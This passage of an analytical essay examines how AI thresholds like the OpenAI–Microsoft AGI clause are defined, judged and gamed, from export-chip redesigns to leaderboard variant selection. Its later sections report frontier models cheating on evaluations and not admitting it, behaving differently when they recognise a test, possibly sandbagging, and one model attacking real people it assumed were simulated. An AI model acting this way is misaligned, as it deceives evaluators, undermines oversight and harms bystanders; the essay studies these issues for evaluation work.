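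The commentator Siegler nevertheless considered the arrangement an obvious conflict of interest, because OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had accepted the board's judgment even though its members could change in a week. Within days of VentureBeat's article, the board dismissed Sam Altman, and by the end of that month only one of the six directors, Adam D'Angelo, still had a seat.

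A profit condition gave Microsoft some protection. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system had to meet this condition as well as the test of outperforming people.

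The figure makes more sense as a debt than as a measure of intelligence. The court's order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the caps on Microsoft's returns from its three main investments as $20 billion, $12 billion and initially $60 billion, which add up to $92 billion. The condition stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI to get out of the partnership before it had repaid Microsoft. It still required judgment, because it depended on how much systems could earn. The parties could have argued for years about whether a model that had earned $10 billion could earn the rest.

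In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, so it would lose much less than before if the panel confirmed AGI.

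The panel did more to address the conflict of interest than to clarify what AGI means. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Siegler doubted that experts could define AGI for the two companies when nobody else had managed to. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they didn't publish either in full.

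Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft no longer needed anyone to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Greg Brockman's suggestion in September that OpenAI had reached AGI had no effect on these terms. Under the October agreement, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, and the revenue payments would have depended on its decision.

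Dates are much easier to apply than any definition of AGI, and both companies can plan around them. But using dates abandons the purpose of the original clause, which OpenAI had described as leaving AGI to the nonprofit and the rest of humanity. A licence that ends in 2032 does that only if AGI arrives afterwards.

### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

The legal economist Louis Kaplow explained in 1992 that settling such questions in advance, by writing a rule instead of a standard, makes more sense the more often people use a provision. A rule takes more work to write because the drafter has to work out the answers beforehand, but it takes less work to apply because nobody has to work them out again in each case.

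Suppose that a detailed rule takes 20 hours to write and one hour to apply, while a standard takes two hours to write and ten to apply. For n cases, the total hours are

rule: 20 + n

standard: 2 + 10n

The two approaches take the same time for two cases, and the rule takes less from the third case onwards. If the issue may never arise, the 20 hours are probably wasted. This helps explain why the 2019 contract defined AGI so loosely.

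A popular forecast question is worth a careful rule, even though it resolves only once and a single use favours a standard. Kaplow also counts the effort of everyone who needs to know what a provision means before they act. If each of 1,800 forecasters needs an extra 15 minutes to guess how a vague question will resolve, the total is 450 hours. The AGI clause had only two main readers, but each could afford a great many hours of lawyers' time, so a vague clause would have become very expensive as soon as either thought it might apply.

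Kaplow's comparison assumes that a good rule can be written with enough effort. With more time, a drafter can settle which leaderboard to use, but no amount of time would let a drafter in 2019 know which abilities the AI of 2026 will have or lack.

### A literal rule and a biased judge

Suppose a literal rule gives the wrong answer in 10 of every 100 cases, because the wording doesn't fit the purpose there. A judge who looks to the purpose avoids those errors but makes honest mistakes in 3 cases. The judge also has a stake in the outcome. In half of the cases the right answer goes against that stake, and the judge gets an extra share b of them wrong as a result:

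judge's errors per 100 cases = 3 + 50b

| Share of inconvenient cases that bias spoils | Judge's errors | Literal rule's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 14% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 23 | 10 |

A slightly biased judge is still better than the rule, but a strongly biased one is more than twice as bad as the rule. Which does better also depends on how well the rule fits its purpose. If the rule fails in only 2 cases out of 100, even a perfectly fair judge does worse. If it fails in 30, the judge does better until bias causes errors in 54 percent of the inconvenient cases. The failure rate of AGI criteria is probably closer to 30 percent than to 2, since new AI systems keep combining abilities in ways the drafters didn't expect.

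Limiting the judge's power greatly reduces errors. Suppose the judge may depart from the rule's wording only in 20 doubtful cases, which include all 10 that the rule gets wrong. Even if bias makes the judge get 40 percent of the inconvenient ones wrong, the judge makes 20 × (0.03 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 4.6 errors, fewer than half as many as the rule. But somebody has to decide which cases are doubtful, and a biased judge given that task will call a case doubtful whenever doing so helps reach the preferred answer.

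A careful forecaster can see in advance that a literal rule will give the wrong result and allow for it, which is hard for anyone to do when a judge's interests are secret.

### Intent, and disagreement about what is clear

The forecasting researcher David Manheim has argued for relying more on principles and stated intent. If a question's author says what the question is meant to find out, the resolver can follow that purpose when the wording would produce an absurd answer. In the earlier example, a takeover of Ford wouldn't count as nationalising an AI lab, even if the author hadn't foreseen it. Forecasters would also have less reason to hunt for loopholes, which teaches readers nothing about the world.

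People disagree about which cases are absurd and which are clear. Traders disagreed about whether Zelensky was wearing a suit, and many on each side thought the answer was obvious. Even careful readers can disagree about the text of a question, and letting an administrator also appeal to its spirit would give forecasters something else to disagree about.

An experiment on law students supports this reply but also suggests a partial remedy. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani reported in 2010 that when students were asked whether a statute was ambiguous, their answers depended heavily on which policy outcome they preferred. When they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree about its meaning, that bias disappeared. A resolver could ask the second question before departing from the text. Better still, a platform could ask several people who haven't made a forecast.

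Manheim's approach seems right for questions whose purpose people can state and share, such as learning whether governments are taking control of AI development. It works less well for AGI. An author who writes "the intent is to capture human-level general intelligence" only repeats the contested concept. "The intent is to learn when companies could replace most office staff" is much more useful, because a resolver could then disregard a failure at an Atari game without deciding what intelligence is.

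### When discretion helps

Discretion can improve a result only where applying a criterion literally gives the wrong one, so the best reason to allow it is that a case may arise that nobody foresaw. When the drafters foresaw a case and chose an answer, a resolver who departs from it overrides their choice. In August 2025, a resolver with discretion could have declared OpenAI's model the best by switching the LMArena adjustment back on. That would have been a reasonable judgment about the models, but unfair to people who had read the rules.

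Whether deciders have a stake in the outcome matters more than their expertise. UMA voters needed no special knowledge to see that Ukraine hadn't yet signed a minerals deal, and an expert who had bet on Yes would have been no more trustworthy than a non-expert who had. Sometimes nobody without a stake knows enough to decide, as when companies judge whether they have crossed their own capability thresholds. A decision is then more credible if it goes against the decider's interests. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI under the old clause, so a declaration would have been weak evidence of AGI. A company is more credible when it announces that it has crossed a threshold that adds to its duties.

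Published intent and written reasons make a judge's bias easier to see and the next ruling easier to predict. An anonymous vote settles one market but gives later traders no explanation to rely on. If UMA's voters had been obliged to explain what "consensus" required, later traders could have used that explanation, and the vague standard would gradually have become more like a rule.

An independent appeal makes a biased judge less dangerous. In the earlier example, suppose a second reviewer corrects half of the wrong rulings and overturns none of the right ones. The judge then remains better than the literal rule until bias affects 34 percent of the inconvenient cases, up from 14 percent without an appeal. If there is no appeal and the judge may profit from the result, a crude rule that isn't wildly wrong is usually safer, and traders can read it before they bet.

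By these standards, the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 was better than OpenAI's board, because it was supposed to be independent. But the companies didn't publish its members or criteria, and they didn't announce any duty to give reasons or any right of appeal. The panel would also probably have ruled only once, so nobody could have judged it by its earlier decisions. The companies could easily have named the members before anyone knew which system they would assess, which would have made it harder for either company to choose experts based on how they were likely to rule.

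## How definitions and measurements are gamed

Even a panel with no stake in the outcome has to rely on evidence, much of it from people who do have a stake. Those people can game a criterion, which means changing whether a case meets it without changing what the drafters wanted it to track. For example, a developer can stop a training run just short of a legal threshold or publish only its best score, and a trader can bring about the event they have bet on.

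### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's more familiar version, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In French-colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

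David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimised, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. In one, regressional Goodhart, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for whatever else raises the score, including luck. A basketball coach who picks players on height alone probably won't get the best team. In another, extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces cases outside the range where the proxy worked. An exam that predicts how well people do a job may predict very little about how well a model trained on every past exam paper would do it.

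Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts it, changing one may fail to affect the other. For example, good answers are often long, but padding a bad answer doesn't improve it. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy, as the rat catchers did.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, optimizing the proxy further eventually stops helping the goal, while in the strong form it harms the goal.

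A score can change without gaming. If a company trains a model on more mathematics and the model gets better at mathematics, its higher score reflects a real improvement. The efficiency gains that weaken compute thresholds are drift rather than gaming, because developers would want cheaper training even if no law mentioned compute. A useful test is whether someone would have made the same choice if the threshold had been somewhere else.

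### Staying below a legal threshold

The best-documented case in AI is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing performance with a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 had a connection speed of exactly 600. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A year after the first rule, the Commerce Department dropped connection speed as a criterion and restricted both the A800 and the H800.

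Nvidia clearly designed the chips to stay within the rule's limit on connection speed. This broke no law, and the slower connections did make the chips somewhat less useful, but DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that they still had much of the capability the rule was meant to withhold. Tesla's Level 2 classification, which kept its customers' driving out of California's reports, is arguably another case.

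Avoidance of training-compute thresholds is still mostly a prediction. There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has kept a model below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to escape a duty. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude models isn't such evidence, since a developer may use less compute simply to save money. Clustering just below a threshold would be stronger evidence. French companies, for example, cluster at 49 employees because extra labour rules begin at 50. A regulator that found many training runs at 9×10^25 FLOP and hardly any at 1.1×10^26 would have good reason to suspect avoidance, but it would need figures that developers mostly keep secret.

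Companies could also use their corporate structure to stay below a compute threshold. The American laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies but, read literally, not their compute, so a group could do the main training run in one subsidiary and the reinforcement learning in another, with neither exceeding 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, seems to have no such clause.

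The European rules are harder to escape this way. Further training by the provider, or on its behalf, counts towards the same model. If several organisations build a model together, the consortium may be the provider, according to the law firm Freshfields. Staying just below the indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP isn't safe either. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, explains that a smaller model can still be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

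Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, companies also have little to gain from not knowing how much compute the original model took, because of the fallback that Slaughter and May's *long awaited gpai guidelines published ahead of 2 august deadline* describes. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 3.3×10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, while one that can't find out can use only 3.3×10^24. Not knowing could help only if the original was below the compute threshold and the Commission had designated it anyway.

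None of these provisions covers a company that stops training at 9.9×10^24 FLOP. American banking law does prohibit this kind of avoidance. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A similar rule for compute would have to distinguish a developer that stopped training to avoid paperwork from one that stopped because the model was finished, which is a better innocent explanation than bank deposits usually have.

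### Publishing the best of 27

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download. The downloadable version gave shorter answers without the experimental version's emoji. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it.

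In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". The episode fits causal Goodhart well, because voters tend to prefer good answers, but a developer can win more votes by changing the style.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Developers could test several versions anonymously and choose which one to release. Several of the authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

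Choosing the best of many results raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. If luck follows a normal distribution, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. The size of a standard deviation depends on the number of votes. For a model against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, it is roughly

347 / √(number of votes)

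points on the Arena scale, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants | Average gain in standard deviations | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues put the advantage much higher. They give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, and luck alone couldn't produce either after a thousand votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table.

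Even a small effect can change the rankings. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer with many entries can exploit that noise by choosing whichever scored highest by chance.

Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. If the variants' true appeal varies as much as their luck does, about half of the winner's expected lead reflects a real advantage, though that advantage is in pleasing Arena's voters.

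The obvious remedy is to collect new votes after a variant wins. If the variant won with 3,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones, the 13-point advantage falls to about 8 points. Counting only the new votes would remove it. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score was "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The site also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard.

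By April 2026, Arena (the site had shortened its name) had a policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, of marking any privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrived. A developer that wants a score before public release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem directly. But developers can still test as many private variants as the site has room for, and the site doesn't publish the losing scores, although Singh and colleagues had recommended that it do so.

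### Leaked questions and shortcuts

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions, or close copies of them, during training. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a benchmark's questions by itself, but a fifth of the questions leaked and it has memorised the answers. Its score will be

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent.

Contamination may be accidental, since benchmarks circulate online and developers train on much of the internet. Researchers can check for it by writing new questions of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost very little. A lower score is harder to interpret when the new test may also be more difficult. For example, GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the rebuilt ExploitBench could reflect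 leaked answers to the original, harder flaws in the new version, or both.

Training on a test's style can raise a model's score even without leaked questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of Arena data. The version trained on none won 23.5 percent of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, while the version whose training mix was 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't translate into a gain on the live leaderboard. Even so, the model's ArenaHard score rose much more than its performance on other tasks, which improved little.

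Models sometimes game evaluations themselves. The UK AI Security Institute checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not acknowledge it when asked. A developer can report a score obtained this way without knowing that the model cheated, so evaluators have to review what the model did as well as count its successes.

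### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, discusses it among other findings from tests before release. In one of those tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

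The 96 percent figure is easy to overinterpret, because considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it or acting on it. A model that wondered about tests just as often during ordinary work would be unable to tell tests from ordinary work. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked evaluation awareness to a choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

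A model's results on a safety test can rise or fall depending on what it is told the test measures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective did. The correct objective and a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

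A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits that finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

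Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real. That seems right, since otherwise any failure could be excused if the model mentioned a simulation.

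The possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming weakens a claim that it is below a capability threshold more than a claim that it is above one. A model can't break into a hardened network without the ability to do so, but it could deliberately fail at a task it can do. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold, and their test flags 90 percent of models above it and none below it. If the model isn't flagged, the chance that it is above the threshold falls to 9 percent. But if 30 percent of the models that the test would otherwise flag recognise it and hold back, the test flags only 63 percent of models above the threshold, and a model that isn't flagged still has a 27 percent chance of being above it.

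The 30 percent figure is invented, and the experiments described here measured behaviour more than hidden ability. Still, repeating the test wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that held back once would probably do so every time. Evaluators need other evidence, such as how the model performs in real work.

Companies and evaluators have started to qualify their claims. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below the threshold for replacing rare experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, but "with some uncertainty".

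Besides awareness, a shortage of hard tasks can make results doubtful. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

### Claiming the label or refusing it

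A company can also gain by claiming or denying a label such as "AGI" or "AI". Under their old contract, OpenAI could have gained by declaring AGI and Microsoft by denying it. A more common incentive is to attract investors. In 2019 the venture firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies described as AI start-ups and found no evidence in 40 percent of them that AI mattered to the product. Start-ups with the label attracted 15 to 50 percent more funding. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

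Those cases were about whether a company used AI at all, which investigators can check. The claim "We have built AGI" is much harder to prove false, so a company that makes it without defining AGI gets the publicity with little legal risk.

The incentive would reverse if the label carried penalties. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, a company might hint to investors that its system is superintelligent but deny this to prosecutors. Tesla did something similar with Full Self-Driving. Courts could discourage such contradictory claims by admitting a company's advertising as evidence of what its system can do.

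Even a statement that adds to a company's duties can attract investors. Anthropic announced in its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI research, and some investors would welcome news that a company expects its progress to double.

### Making the event happen

A trader who can't influence the resolver may be able to influence the event. On a call with investors in October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, mentioned that people were betting on which words would come up, and then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". The markets on those words were presumably meant to provide information about the company's plans, but Armstrong met their conditions by reading a list that revealed nothing about those plans.

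Someone may have tampered with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris to win bets on Polymarket, which was using the station to settle bets on the day's temperature. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature jumped and quickly fell again. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) puts the bets on the two days at about $1.4 million, more than double the usual amount for each market. Several new accounts won large sums, according to DL News. The national weather agency, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions a hair dryer, a lighter and coincidence as possible explanations, and nobody had proved tampering at that point.

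Suppose a share in an unlikely outcome trades at 5 cents and pays a dollar if the outcome happens. Someone who buys 50,000 shares spends $2,500 and makes a profit of $47,500 if it does. This creates an incentive to interfere whenever the profit outweighs the expense of interfering and the risk of punishment. But the trader may not be able to buy that many shares at 5 cents, and a sudden surge of betting can attract attention, as it did in Paris.

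Forecast questions about AI can be easy to influence because many depend on announcements, such as a company's one-day pause in training or a developer's statement that its model meets Metaculus's conditions for weakly general AI. An employee who has bet on such a question could push for wording in a press release that helps them win. This is less likely on Metaculus, where forecasters mostly earn reputation, than on a market with real money.

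Trading on inside knowledge is a different problem from gaming a question's definition. An employee who bets on a release date they already know cheats other traders, but the answer to the question is still correct.

### What the countermeasures stop and what they cost

| Countermeasure | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several proxies | Tricks that work on only one measure | More testing, and arguments over how to combine the results |
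| Private tests | Leaked questions and training to the test | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Random audits | False reports and undisclosed test runs | Staff, and access to confidential records |
| Purpose clauses | Arrangements that exist only to avoid a rule | Predictability, and reliance on a fair decider |
| Payments for loopholes | Gaps that a careful reader can find | Money, time and false alarms |

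How a drafter should combine several proxies depends on whether people want to avoid the classification or earn it. If they want to avoid it, any one proxy should be enough to trigger it. Under the EU's rules, a developer that keeps compute low can still face designation for capability. The heaviest American duties apply only when both compute and revenue are high, so a company can escape them by staying below either threshold. If people want to earn a label, the drafter should require all the proxies, so that a trick on one test isn't enough. An honest candidate then has to wait for the slowest test. If a weather market used the median reading from three stations, a cheat would have to heat at least two of them.

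Private questions are probably the best protection against contamination, and ARC Prize used them for its tests of Astra. They don't stop a developer from choosing the best of many variants, and a model may still detect that it is being tested. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, so the organiser needs to be someone they trust.

Random audits deter violations only if the penalty is large enough. If auditors would catch one violation in ten and the fine is $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, the expected fine is $100,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under two hours. Bad publicity would have to deter such a company more than the fine, unless audits were nearly certain to catch the violation.

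A purpose clause is the only one of these measures that can deal with a trick nobody foresaw. But it has the usual risks of discretion and vagueness, so it works much better when the European Commission applies it than when an anonymous vote decides, and much better when the consequence is a duty to report than when it is a prison sentence.

Paying people to find loopholes before publication is cheap, and it catches mistakes while the drafter can still correct them without harming anyone. A forecasting platform could offer $500 to anyone who described a plausible event that would meet a question's wording but defeat its purpose. Someone would surely have noticed the one-day pause. But a trader who expects to make $47,500 from a loophole won't sell it for $500, and a company's lawyers have even more reason to keep quiet. The payments work best for loopholes that many people could spot, because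 anyone who keeps one secret risks someone else reporting it first.
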